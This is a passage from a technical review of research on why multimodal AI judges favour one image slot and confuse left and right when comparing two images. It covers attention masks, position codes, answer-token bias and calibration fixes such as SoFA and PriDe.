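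Ianaro and colleagues also tested two larger models. Gemma-4-31B reached 91% accuracy on the altered recipes but gave no usable answer to 38.6% of the requests. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 83%, depending on how the request arranged the pictures and text. Because the researchers randomised which series came first, these accuracies do not show whether the larger models still favoured a slot.

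*MM-JudgeBias*, the broadest survey of multimodal judges, tested 26 models, but mainly on scoring single answers, where there is no second slot. Lee and colleagues reversed the order for only five judges, on 200 questions about images with two written answers each. The judges varied widely in how well they kept to the same answer, and in general padding an answer with filler swayed them more than moving it did.

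In their main results, larger models were not consistently more reliable judges either. The average reliability score across nine kinds of disturbance, none of which changed the order, was 0.738 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 0.678 for the 30-billion-parameter model of the same series. LLaVA-Critic scored 0.647 with 7 billion parameters and 0.628 with 72 billion.

### Early slots, late slots and the newest models

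In studies that measured which slot judges favor when comparing images, it was nearly always the first. Qwen3-VL-4B, all five open models that Chang and colleagues tested, and the LLaVA judges of image series favor the first slot, as does Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly. SmolVLM2 is the exception, but only when it sees three images.

Models that judge written summaries vary more in which slot they favour. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second slot, while DeepSeek-V3.1's preference depended on where the source article was placed. A correction that assumes a preference for the first slot could therefore make some judges worse.

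None of these studies tested a model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 series. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' test of edited pictures, in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept most of their verdicts. It is reasonable to expect their successors to do at least as well, but this is a guess. Qwen3.5-Plus, also a recent model, changed most of its verdicts in the same test.

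## Why does a model favour one slot?

A language model gets information about order from its position codes and its causal mask. If both treated two images alike, and no label such as "Image 1" distinguished them, swapping the red car and the blue car would change nothing. A slot preference must therefore come from the position codes, the mask or the labels. This does not explain why most models that judge images favour the first slot and some show almost no preference.

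Researchers have proposed four specific causes: one-way attention between images, a built-in preference for certain answer tokens, a mismatch between the image a model attends to and the one it names, and habits learned from training text. The most convincing tests change the suspected cause and check whether the preference for one slot disappears, but some proposals are supported only by correlations.

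### Causal attention and position codes

Position codes and causal attention both give a model information about order, so removing one leaves the other in place. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that models trained without position codes still learn where tokens are (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*). They suspect that causal attention lets a token estimate how many others precede it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced position bias in text models to both sources (*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*). Their remedy lets documents attend to each other in both directions and arranges them by the model's attention instead of their order in the prompt.

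Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the two sources separately and together in three small multimodal models. The models saw an image, a question and four written answers without letter labels, with the answers arranged in all 24 possible orders. The researchers could tie an answer's position code to its content, so that the code stayed the same wherever the answer appeared, and could do the same with the mask. The table shows how often, across 75 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the same answer in all 24 orders.

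| | Ordinary mask | Mask tied to content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position codes | 49.3% | 26.7% |
| Position codes tied to content | 20.0% | 96.0% |

Changing either source alone made the model more dependent on order, perhaps because the codes and the mask then conflicted in a way that never occurred in training. Changing both removed nearly all of the dependence, and the other two models reached 94.6%. This is causal evidence, although the change also lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 38.9% to 32.4%.

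In the same study, Cheng and colleagues also tested models on pairs of images. Without retraining the models, they gave both images the same starting position and blocked attention between them, so only the text after the images could combine the two. One task had 153 comparison questions about two book covers, and the other had 1,000 yes/no questions about two images. Swapping the two images did not change the right answer.

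| Model | Book covers: same answer in both orders | Book covers: accuracy | Yes/no: same answer in both orders | Yes/no: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.2 → 99.4% | 74.8 → 77.8% | 73.5 → 98.8% | 77.8 → 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.9 → 98.0% | 61.4 → 84.0% | 81.5 → 98.2% | 66.3 → 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 90.9 → 96.1% | 52.9 → 80.4% | 87.9 → 99.5% | 76.6 → 75.9% |

Rounding probably explains much of what remains. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so changing the order can slightly change the total. In the test with written answers, LLaVA became fully consistent once the researchers used more precise numbers.

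This is the most direct evidence on why a model's answer about two images depends on their order. It does not quite explain slot preference, because the questions did not involve choosing a slot. A judge that must answer "1" or "2" needs a way to tell which image is which, and it could still prefer the label "1" after the change.

Blocking attention between images may also make a judge less accurate. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B through which the second image's tokens draw on matching regions of the first. Blocking them lowered accuracy more than blocking randomly chosen heads did. The one-way attention that makes the two images unequal therefore also helps this model compare them.

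Attention masks differ between models. According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Qwen3-VL applies causal attention to image tokens, while Gemma-3 lets all the tokens within one image attend to each other. With two separate images, Gemma-3's first image still can't attend to the second. In a joined picture, its mask would treat the left and right cars alike, so comparing the two formats in Gemma-3 would be a simple test of how much the mask matters.

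### How accurately models read each position

A model could also favour one slot because it extracts more information from an image in that position. Tian and colleagues built a task called Position-wise Question Answering to measure this. The model receives several images and one question, such as how many cats there are, and returns a list with one answer per image. The researchers made each set by grouping images that share a question in an existing collection of single-image questions. They used 1,000 sets each of 5, 10, 15 and 20 images, and reshuffled each set four times so that differences in content would largely even out across positions.

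Most open models were most accurate on the last images. With ten images, OpenFlamingo got 51.8% right in the first position and 59.7% in the last. With twenty, it got 36.8% and 50.2%, while guessing would have given 34.5%. GPT-4o did better at the beginning and end than in the middle.

However, uneven reading alone doesn't explain why a judge keeps choosing the same slot. A model that sees the second car more clearly should notice both its merits and its faults, so it would choose that car more often when it is better and less often when it is worse. These open models also read the last images best, whereas most of the judges tested on image comparisons favour the first slot. The two findings come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

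Tian and colleagues looked for the cause of the uneven reading by changing the attention mask in two ways. In one version each image could attend only to itself, and in the other every image could attend to every other. Both versions evened out accuracy across positions but lowered it overall, especially the one that isolated the images. The researchers conclude that causal attention between images is the main source of the bias. The experiment supports a causal role but doesn't show that it is the main one, because accuracy can even out when a model simply gets worse at its best positions. The position codes also stayed the same, so the test can't show whether they or the mask contribute more. In tests with written answers, Cheng and colleagues found that changing the mask alone made results worse.

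Their remedy, SoFA (short for "soft attention"), opens the blocked links only partly. The new mask is a weighted average of the two extremes:

M = (1 − σ) · M_causal + σ · M_two-way.

SoFA keeps the full weight of 1 on links from a later image to an earlier one, and gives a weight of σ to links from an earlier image to a later one, which are normally blocked. With σ = 0.5, if the red car comes first, its tokens can attend to the blue car's at half strength. Text attention stays causal. SoFA applies the new mask only in every second layer, to stay closer to the model's training conditions, and the user picks σ for each task using 32 labelled examples.

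SoFA made five open models much less sensitive to order. On BLINK benchmark questions whose answers do not depend on image order, Idefics2 gave conflicting answers in its best and worst orderings on 41.6% of questions without SoFA and 12.4% with it. For InternVL2, the share fell from 30.2% to 7.2%. Average accuracy across benchmarks rose by two to three points. On NLVR2, a benchmark of image pairs, four of the models gained 1.5 to 3.2 points and Mantis lost 0.3.

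Tian and colleagues list SoFA's weaknesses in their supplement. The method is very sensitive to σ, and no single value suits every task. The best value was 0.75 for NLVR2's pairs and 0.25 for a video benchmark, where order carries meaning, so each new task needs its own labelled examples to set σ. SoFA also may not suit models such as Flamingo, which do not place image tokens in the same sequence as the text. Because it changes the model's internals, customers of closed models can't use it.

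### A preference for certain answer tokens

A model might start with a preference for the letter "A", whatever it stands for. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined this in 20 text-only models. On 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

Two changes to the questions help show whether a model favours an option's letter or its position. Shuffling the letters means that the first option might be labelled C, so letter and position no longer always match. Removing the letters and asking for the answer itself leaves only position. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points with ordinary questions, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so its preference was mostly for particular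 letters. Other models, including Llama-30B, still had a clear preference for certain positions.

The preference seems to depend less on letter labels when models judge images. In Seo's test, Qwen3-VL-4B still favoured the first slot when arbitrary codes replaced the letters. But letters can still make the bias worse. When Cheng and colleagues labelled their written answers with letters and asked for a letter, LLaVA-1.5 chose the same answer in every order on 17.3% of questions, compared with 61.3% without letters.

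Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, which removes the preference without establishing whether it belongs to the letter or the slot. It assumes that the probability of each answer token is proportional to a fixed preference for that token multiplied by the probability the model would give the attached content without that preference. On a small sample of questions, which need no labelled answers, PriDe rotates the contents through the letters and averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Because each letter has been paired with every content, only the preference remains. PriDe averages this preference over the sample and divides the answer probabilities for all other questions by it, so the model needs to see those questions only once.

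For two images, the preference that PriDe measures is the b of the additive model. A developer would measure b on a few pairs and subtract the average, b̄, from the log-odds of every other pair:

corrected log-odds = L(x, y) − b̄.

In the car example, b was 1.0. With the red car first, the log-odds in its favour were 0.5, and subtracting b gives −0.5, so the blue car wins. With the blue car first, the log-odds in its favour fall from 1.5 to 0.5, so it wins again. With this correction, each new pair needs one request instead of two. But if b is 0.2 for some pairs and 1.8 for others, subtracting 1.0 from all of them leaves the first group with a bias of 0.8 towards the second slot and the other group with a bias of 0.8 towards the first.

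### When attention and the answer disagree

Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, argue that this happens with images. They gave models several photographs and a caption and asked for the number of the matching photograph. With eight photographs, LLaVA-OneVision chose position 7 48.96% of the time and never chose position 4, even when the matching photograph was there. When the match was in position 7, it was right 98.87% of the time. The bias appeared whether the labels were digits, upper-case or lower-case letters, Roman numerals or number words, so no single token explains it.

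The model often attended most to the right photograph even when it gave the wrong answer. The researchers measured how much the last token of the request attended to each photograph. With eight photographs, the right one received the most attention in 80.8% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 31.6%. The attention figure rose to 91.2% after they corrected for the extra attention that some positions always receive. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) found single heads whose attention picks out the target image, concentrated in the same narrow band of middle layers in all four models it tested. In *VisionQ*, attention picked out the relevant evidence, but two small judge models kept naming the same slot in 73.8% and 53.5% of cases when the images moved along by one place.

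Xian and colleagues use attention to correct the answer in six steps:

1. Take five examples with known answers and rotate the images until the right one has stood in every slot.
2. For each slot that can hold the right image, record the average probability that the model gives to every answer.
3. Divide the right answer's probability by a fixed factor, γ, which stands for the visual evidence. What remains is a bias profile for that slot. (γ is the largest ratio found between the probability of a right answer and that of a wrong one.)
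4. Record the average attention that each slot receives over all rotations, which reflects position alone.
5. For a new request, measure the attention on each image in the two layers that attend most to images, and divide it by the slot's average. After sharpening, this gives a probability for each slot that it holds the right image.
6. Average the bias profiles, weighted by these probabilities, and divide the model's answer by the result.

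If the two cars served as the calibration example and attention pointed firmly to the blue one, the correction would subtract nothing from the log-odds when the blue car came first and 2.0 when it came second. The log-odds would then be 1.5 in favour of the blue car in both orders, giving it a 0.82 probability of winning, compared with 0.62 under PriDe, which always subtracts 1.0. But if attention pointed firmly to the red car, the judge would wrongly choose the red car in both orders.

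Xian and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 captions with four photographs each and gave PriDe the same five calibration examples. They also tried telling the model that the images had been randomly shuffled and that it should consider them without bias.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-OneVision-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.7% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Told that the images were shuffled | 49.0% | 50.5% | 67.5% |
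| PriDe | 63.8% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| Attention-guided correction | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

The warning lowered accuracy in all three models. A similar instruction had not helped GPT-3.5-turbo with text either. PriDe helped two models and hardly changed the third. According to Xian and colleagues, PriDe falls short because the bias depends on where the correct image is. LLaVA-OneVision gave almost the same spread of answers whether the match was in position 6, 7 or 8, so subtracting one constant can't separate those cases.

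They also tested SoFA, which reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 67.5% to 59.7% with four photographs and made little difference with eight. However, they describe SoFA as replacing causal attention with two-way attention and needing no calibration data, so they may have tested the extreme setting, σ = 1, rather than the tuned version that Tian and colleagues recommend.

The results show that these models often contain the right answer without giving it, but not why they answer wrongly. With four photographs, LLaVA-OneVision's adjusted attention alone was right 96.1% of the time, so most of the gain to 98.7% comes from using attention, which was more accurate than the model's own answer. When the photographs were similar, however, unadjusted attention was less accurate than the model's answer, at 42.4% against 49.6%. Xian and colleagues suggest that a positional preference overrides the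 visual evidence at the output stage, but they did not intervene on that stage.

When a model searches for a matching photograph, the most relevant image is also the right answer, but when it compares quality, a warped wheel may draw its attention to the car that should lose. Xian and colleagues ran their method on six other tasks with several images. Visual quality, the task closest to judging, was the only one where attention alone did no better than the model (49.0% against 49.8%), though the full correction reached 53.0%. On a test for forged images, attention alone raised accuracy from 35.0% to 86.0%.

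### Left and right in a joined picture

A model might favour one slot in a joined picture because its vision encoder represents some regions better than others. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (*Beyond the Vision Encoder*, 2026) tested this with 10,000 captioned pictures. They placed each picture among eight unrelated ones in a three-by-three grid, moved it through all nine cells, and asked whether any picture in the grid matched its caption.

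Accuracy varied with the cell, from 65.9% to 77.8% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 80.0% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It didn't fall steadily with distance from the text, which is evidence against the idea that position codes simply weaken the influence of distant tokens. Average accuracy across the three cells in the left column was within 1.3 points of the average for the right column in four of the five main models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.9 points higher on the right.

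The researchers tested the encoder by pasting single pictures onto a white background in each position and comparing the resulting image vectors with the caption's. The similarity hardly changed with position, so they attribute the bias to the language model, specifically its causal attention. Their evidence for this is indirect. Average similarity could miss the loss of a small detail, and a test with single pictures cannot show whether neighbouring pictures interfere with each other.

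Their remedy adds a summary of the whole image to every image token. If g is the average of all the image's tokens, each token v becomes

v′ = v + λ(1 − cos(v, g)) g,

where cos measures how similar v already is to g, and λ limits the amount added. After light fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, LLaVA-v1.6's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.8%, and the variance between cells fell from 14.9 to 8.1. But Zhu and colleagues compared these models with the originals, not with models that had received the same fine-tuning without the summary. Every grid also contained the matching picture, so "yes" was always correct. A model that had merely learned to say yes more often would look both more accurate and less biased.

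Models may also learn the preference from training text, since people who write from left to right may describe pictures in that order. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) joined 50 pairs of object photographs side by side, in both orders, and asked models to "Describe the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first 97% of the time, as did AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, which is written from right to left.

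Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that reading direction isn't the main cause and that the model's architecture probably is. Their experiment is too weak to support this conclusion. AIN's developers fine-tuned an existing model, which, as the researchers acknowledge, may have kept biases from its earlier training, and the prompt reported in the study is in English. The researchers also checked the instructions given to annotators who described images for two large training sets, and found no rule to start on the left. The annotators could still have started there, and the researchers did not count how often they did.

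A judge can describe the left car first and still choose the one on the right. The 97% figure would therefore matter for judging only if the picture described first also won more often, which this experiment did not measure.

### From many images to two

Position effects tend to be larger with more images. OpenFlamingo's gap between the first and last positions grew from 8 points with ten images to 13 with twenty. In Xian and colleagues' test, LLaVA-OneVision's answers were less accurate than following its adjusted attention, by 29 points with four photographs and 60 with eight. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found a similar change with written answers. Two small InternVL models were nearly unbiased when choosing between two options and moderately biased with three or four.

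GPT-4o's weakness in the middle can't occur with two images, because a pair has no middle. A preference for position 7 of 8 also doesn't show whether a model would favour the first or second image in a pair. The direction of the effect varies too. Tian and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the last images, but in *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026), InternVL3.5-8B gave earlier images more attention in sets of two to six, whatever the task.

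Two interventions have been tested on image pairs. Giving both images the same positions and blocking attention between them made answers almost independent of order, and SoFA improved accuracy for most models. These results are good evidence that position codes and causal attention allow order to affect a comparison, but they don't explain which slot a model favours. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, LLaVA models strongly favoured the first written answer while Qwen models showed little bias, although both families use causal attention. Something in training probably sets the direction and strength of the bias, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data.

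None of these interventions on attention or position codes were done on a judge deciding which of two generated images is better. For that task, the only direct test of a cause is Seo's, in which changing the labels ruled out the letter A as the cause for one small model.

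## Why do models confuse the words left and right?

When a judge compares two cars in a joined picture, it has to name the side with the better car. If the red car on the left has a warped wheel, the correct verdict is "right". The judge could wrongly answer "left" because the model's representation of the picture doesn't record which car is on which side, because the language model has that information and still picks the other word, or because a false sentence in a written analysis determines the verdict.

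Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, but only with questions about objects within one image, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. The results help explain how models handle direction, but they don't show how often a judge names the wrong candidate when comparing two.

### How direction reaches the language model

A model can get direction from an image in three ways. The vision encoder gives each patch a position code, the language model gives each image token a position number and a place in the sequence, and the patches contain visual clues, such as which way a handle points. Flipping an image changes all three together. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed them separately.

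In their main experiment, the researchers leave every pixel in place and mirror only the vision encoder's width positions. If the patches form W columns, numbered from 0, a patch in column w gets the position code of column W − 1 − w. In a grid of 16 columns, a cup in column 2 gets the code for column 13. The researchers then use 383 left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark to check whether the model answers as it does when they flip the image itself.

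| Model | Left-right accuracy | Matches flipped-image answer, no edit | Matches it with the encoder's width positions mirrored | Answers changed by mirroring the language model's position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 46.0% | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 8.6% | 93.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 6.3% | 89.6% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 19.8% | 84.3% | 2.5% |
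| InternVL3-8B | 93.2% | 8.6% | 93.2% | 1.2% |

The last column covers only questions the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image. When the encoder's position codes were intact, this edit changed at most 2.8% of these answers in any model or set-up Cui and colleagues tried. They base their main conclusion on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B often answers "left" for both an image and its mirror image.

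The encoder's width positions are also necessary. Removing them from three of the models reduced left-right accuracy to between 48% and 50% but changed above-below accuracy by at most 5.6 points.

Editing the language model's position numbers had little effect in Qwen2.5-VL, but this is weak evidence because the model's width numbers barely affect the calculation within one image. InternVL3-2B is a better test because the same edit changes the calculation much more, and it still altered only 2.5% of answers. Mirroring the order of the image tokens also had little effect in all three model families.

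### What the mirror experiment leaves open

The model has only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes its answer will produce the opposite word. The researchers therefore also rearranged the width positions in ways that are not mirror images. Shifting them by half the width of the grid flipped 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers that the model had got right for both versions of the image, which is close to the effect of mirroring them.

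Random rearrangements flipped fewer answers. The share they flipped was 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points higher when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, which suggests that the answer depends on the order. But even rearrangements that kept the order flipped 16.6% to 43.5% of answers, so part of the effect comes from the disruption itself.

What'sUp, a benchmark of photographs with four possible answers (left, right, on and under), separates reversal from disruption better. In four models, the mirror switched 72.1% to 94.9% of correct left-right answers to the opposite side. When random rearrangements changed an answer in the Qwen models, the share of new answers that named the opposite side was usually below the one third expected by chance. The half-grid shift again had much the same effect as the mirror.

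The shift exchanges the left and right halves of the grid, which reverses any two objects on opposite sides of the middle. This may explain some of the flipped answers, but not all, because in InternVL3-2B the shift flipped 96.8% of answers even when the objects kept their order. The model may judge by which half of the picture an object is in instead of which object is further left. Both rules give the same answer for two candidates of equal size joined side by side.

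### Why the answer can still be wrong

If the encoder supplies the direction, many errors must arise later. Cui and colleagues looked for these errors by swapping the two objects in each question, so that "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?" became "Is the plate to the left or right of the cup?" The swap reverses the correct answer. Three models gave the same answer to both versions on 64% to 93% of the questions they got wrong, which included above-below questions.

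A model would produce this pattern if it had a fixed preference for one answer, failed to locate the objects, or failed to connect the direction to the correct object. It might also ignore the plate and report which side of the picture the cup is on.

A fixed preference explains much of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's left-right confusion. The model answered "left" to 71.0% of the questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. Of its left-right errors, 93.2% matched its answer when shown a blank image, compared with 62.5% of its correct answers. However, CV-Bench always lists "left" as option A, so we can't tell from the 71.0% whether the model prefers the word or the letter.

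A test on SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial tasks, also suggests that the confusion comes from the language model. The fine-tuned language model kept the full gain from fine-tuning when it was combined with the original vision encoder. When the fine-tuned encoder was combined with the original language model, accuracy was 4.1 points below that of the original model. The test covered only one fine-tuned model, and the two parts may work badly together because they were not trained together.

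### A preference for letters

In *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong*, Zeno, Jedidi and Gomez (2025) examined how the multiple-choice format affects answers to spatial questions. They showed models photographs from the What'sUp dataset, each with four captions, and tested every possible order of the captions. For example, one set of captions described a beer bottle as on, under, to the left of or to the right of an armchair.

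They summarised the answers in confusion matrices, with a row for each correct caption's letter and a column for each letter the model chose. Each caption appears equally often under each letter, so a model without a letter preference would choose each letter 25% of the time. The column totals for six of the nine models show how far those models' choices were from 25%.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
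|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5 XXL) | 58% | 14% | 16% | 12% | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52% | 37% | 6% | 5% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38% | 17% | 22% | 23% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 29% | 33% | 21% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Llama3-8B) | 9% | 35% | 33% | 24% | 76% |

Chi-squared tests showed that every model's choices differed significantly from an even split. Zeno and colleagues also tested whether the chosen letter depended on the correct one. It did for every model, so none chose blindly, but the strength of the dependence varied. They measured it with Theil's U, which is 0 when the two letters are independent and 1 when the correct letter fully determines the choice. With capital letters, U ranged from 0.12 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 0.50 for LLaVA-1.6 with Llama3-8B.

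The labels also affect which option a model chooses. When the researchers replaced the capital letters with lower-case ones, Qwen2-VL-7B chose the first label 31% of the time instead of 52%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 54%. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that such preferences are especially common when the options resemble each other.

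These matrices measure a preference for letters, not for the words "left" and "right", so they would not reveal even a model that always confused the two words. When the correct caption is at A, the caption with the opposite direction appears equally often at B, C and D, so that model's errors would spread evenly across the row, as random errors would. To find a preference for a word, one would have to sort the same answers by caption instead of by letter.

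### A preference for words

*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (June 2026) provides direct evidence that the words themselves matter. The researchers rendered scenes with two objects, such as a sphere and a cube, and asked nine open models where one object was relative to the other. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it in every order of the options, so a preference for a particular option letter or position couldn't produce a correct score.

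Some models always chose correctly between "left" and "right" but failed when "behind" was a third option. The researchers selected 55 extreme cases from seven models, in which the model was perfect with two words but its accuracy fell by at least 80 points when they added a particular third word. In 97.7% of the errors, the model chose the added word.

The drop in accuracy came mainly from the spatial meaning of the added word, not from having more options. Adding an irrelevant word ("quartz", "violin" or "lantern") lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average, compared with 97.8 points for a spatial word. When the researchers kept only two options by replacing the original wrong option with the spatial word, accuracy still fell from 100% to 16.3%.

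The correct relation was still present inside the models, and the error arose when the language model selected a word. A simple classifier (a linear probe), trained on the vector of the last token in the request, identified the correct relation 99.8% of the time even when the model answered wrongly. With a blank image, the classifier was right only 13.7% of the time, so it wasn't just reading the answer from the wording. Copying this vector from the two-word request into the three-word request restored the correct answer when done about 60% of the way through the layers or later.

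The remedy was a small amount of training with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The training images showed just one pair of objects, a pyramid and a torus, and the training changed only the language model. On the 55 cases, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 91.7% with three words and from 3.8% to 81.6% with four. The largest gains with four words on three public benchmarks were 68.0, 32.6 and 20.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers worked about as well, but changing the instructions did not, as the best of three prompts reached only 10.7%.

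These gains are likely to be smaller for a strong judge choosing between two sides. On questions with two options, Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 1.3 to 2.4 points on the public benchmarks. Such a judge also never has "behind" as an option. In 23 of the 55 cases, the model still chose the same word when all four directions were available. That word was "behind" in 15 cases, "left" in four and "right" in four. So "left" and "right" can have this effect, but there is less evidence for them than for "behind".

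### When written reasoning replaces the image

Many judges write an analysis before giving a verdict. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) compared direct answers with answers that followed a short written explanation, which was prompted by "Let's think step by step."

| Model | Mixed spatial questions, direct → with reasoning | BLINK relation questions, direct → with reasoning | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right |
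|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 → 71.5% | 82.5 → 70.6% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 → 82.1% | 87.4 → 75.5% | 12.9% | 14.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 → 84.5% | 88.8 → 84.6% | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 → 67.2% | 67.8 → 62.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 → 72.8% | 69.2 → 69.9% | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 → 87.6% | 88.1 → 85.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
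| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 → 85.8% | 85.3 → 85.3% | 6.3% | 10.8% |

None of these columns covers only left-right questions. The mixed set also includes questions about height, depth and distance. The last two columns come from 2,831 questions about which of two shapes is in front. They show the share of all questions on which reasoning changed the answer.

The extra length of the text did not cause the drop in accuracy. Filler text of the same length, placed in a separate turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points compared with direct answers. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. Zhang found that 57% of the lost answers followed a false statement about the two shapes. Another 24% followed a true statement from which the model drew the wrong conclusion, and the rest followed reasoning that stated no relation between the shapes.

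Models most often drew wrong conclusions when the question reversed the written statement. After correctly writing that F is in front of K, they answered questions such as "Is K behind F?" wrongly 29.5% of the time. They were wrong 2.4% of the time when the question repeated the written relation. A judge makes a similar reversal when it finds a fault in the left car and must therefore choose the one on the right, although Zhang did not test such verdicts.

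One of Zhang's experiments isolated left and right by using 151 photographs and their mirror images. The score is how much more often a model gives the original answer to the original photograph than to its mirror image, so a model that always follows the image scores 100 points. Seven models averaged 69.6 points when they answered directly. Zhang then kept each model's reasoning about the original photograph, without its conclusion, and changed only the image. The average fell to 3.4 points. The written relation was false in 125 cases, and the models never used the image to correct it.

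In this experiment, models that stated a relation got it wrong 3% to 24% of the time, while their direct answers were wrong 7% to 25% of the time. Writing the relation down therefore didn't make left-right errors more common, but it made them much harder to undo. This is a risk for prompts that ask a judge to describe each image first.

### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Closed models did better in a similar experiment with overlapping shapes. Zhang kept each model's reasoning and swapped which shape was in front. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new image, with scores of 74 to 92 points on the same scale. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 scored between 1 and 4. But Zhang had turned off hidden reasoning for those three, so that setting may explain the difference.

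Claude Opus 5.5 noticed when the image changed and no longer matched its text, but it didn't correct statements that had been false from the start. The image stays the same while a judge writes an analysis and then a verdict, so noticing changes offers little protection against mistakes in the analysis.

Reasoning can still help. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) found that only the best reasoning models solved its spatial tasks, and that models had more trouble with reasoning than with locating the objects. In Zhang's tests, two open models trained to reason, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, became 4 to 10 points more accurate on the overlapping shapes when they reasoned first. Their written reasoning was more accurate than their direct answers, which was not true of most of the other models that could read the overlap.

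Some errors occur because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of the person pictured. A person facing the camera has their left hand on the viewer's right, so "a missing finger on the left hand" can refer to either side of the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on such ambiguities and found their answers inconsistent. A model comparing two images could therefore report a fault on the wrong side of one image even when it correctly identifies which image is on the left.

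### What this means for two candidates side by side

In a joined picture, the vision encoder's position codes distinguish the left half from the right, which should make the direction available to the language model. But some models cut large pictures into tiles and encode each one separately. When Cui and colleagues split images into two side-by-side tiles, InternVL3-2B's left-right accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7%. Swapping the tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%, which suggests the language model was using the tiles' order.

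By default, InternVL3 receives a small overview of the whole image along with the tiles. With this overview included, mirroring the order of the tiles changed few answers. A developer who joins two candidate images into one for a model of this kind should therefore keep the overview, especially if the candidates meet at a tile boundary.

Cui and colleagues' test of exchanging the objects suggests a similar check for judges, though none of these studies included it. One can ask a judge which image is better and then which is worse, without moving the images. A judge that answers "left" both times either favours the word or fails to connect its judgement to a side.

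With log-odds, this check can separate a preference for the word from a preference for the left slot. Let m be the judge's preference for the blue car, s the extra appeal that either car gains from being on the left, and c a preference for the word "left". The log-odds for "left" are then

- m + s + c when the blue car is on the left and the question asks for the better image;
- −m − s + c when the question asks for the worse image instead;
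- −m + s + c when the cars change places and the question asks for the better image.

Half the sum of the first two readings is c. Half the sum of the first and third is s + c, which is the whole slot preference b from the additive model. For example, if m is 0.5, s is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the three readings are 1.5, −0.7 and 0.5. Then c = (1.5 − 0.7)/2 = 0.4, b = (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, and s = b − c = 0.6.

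The calculation assumes that the judge treats "worse" as the exact opposite of "better", which might not be true if the judge handles negative questions badly. Neither the calculation nor order reversal detects a judge that consistently attributes the red car's warped wheel to the blue car.

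## Why do models credit one image with what is in the other?

A wrong-image claim is a statement about one image that is false of that image but true of the other. If the statement is true of neither image, the judge has invented it. For example, a judge that reports a warped wheel on the blue car makes a wrong-image claim if the warped wheel is only in the other image. If it reports a cracked windscreen and neither image shows one, it has invented the fault.

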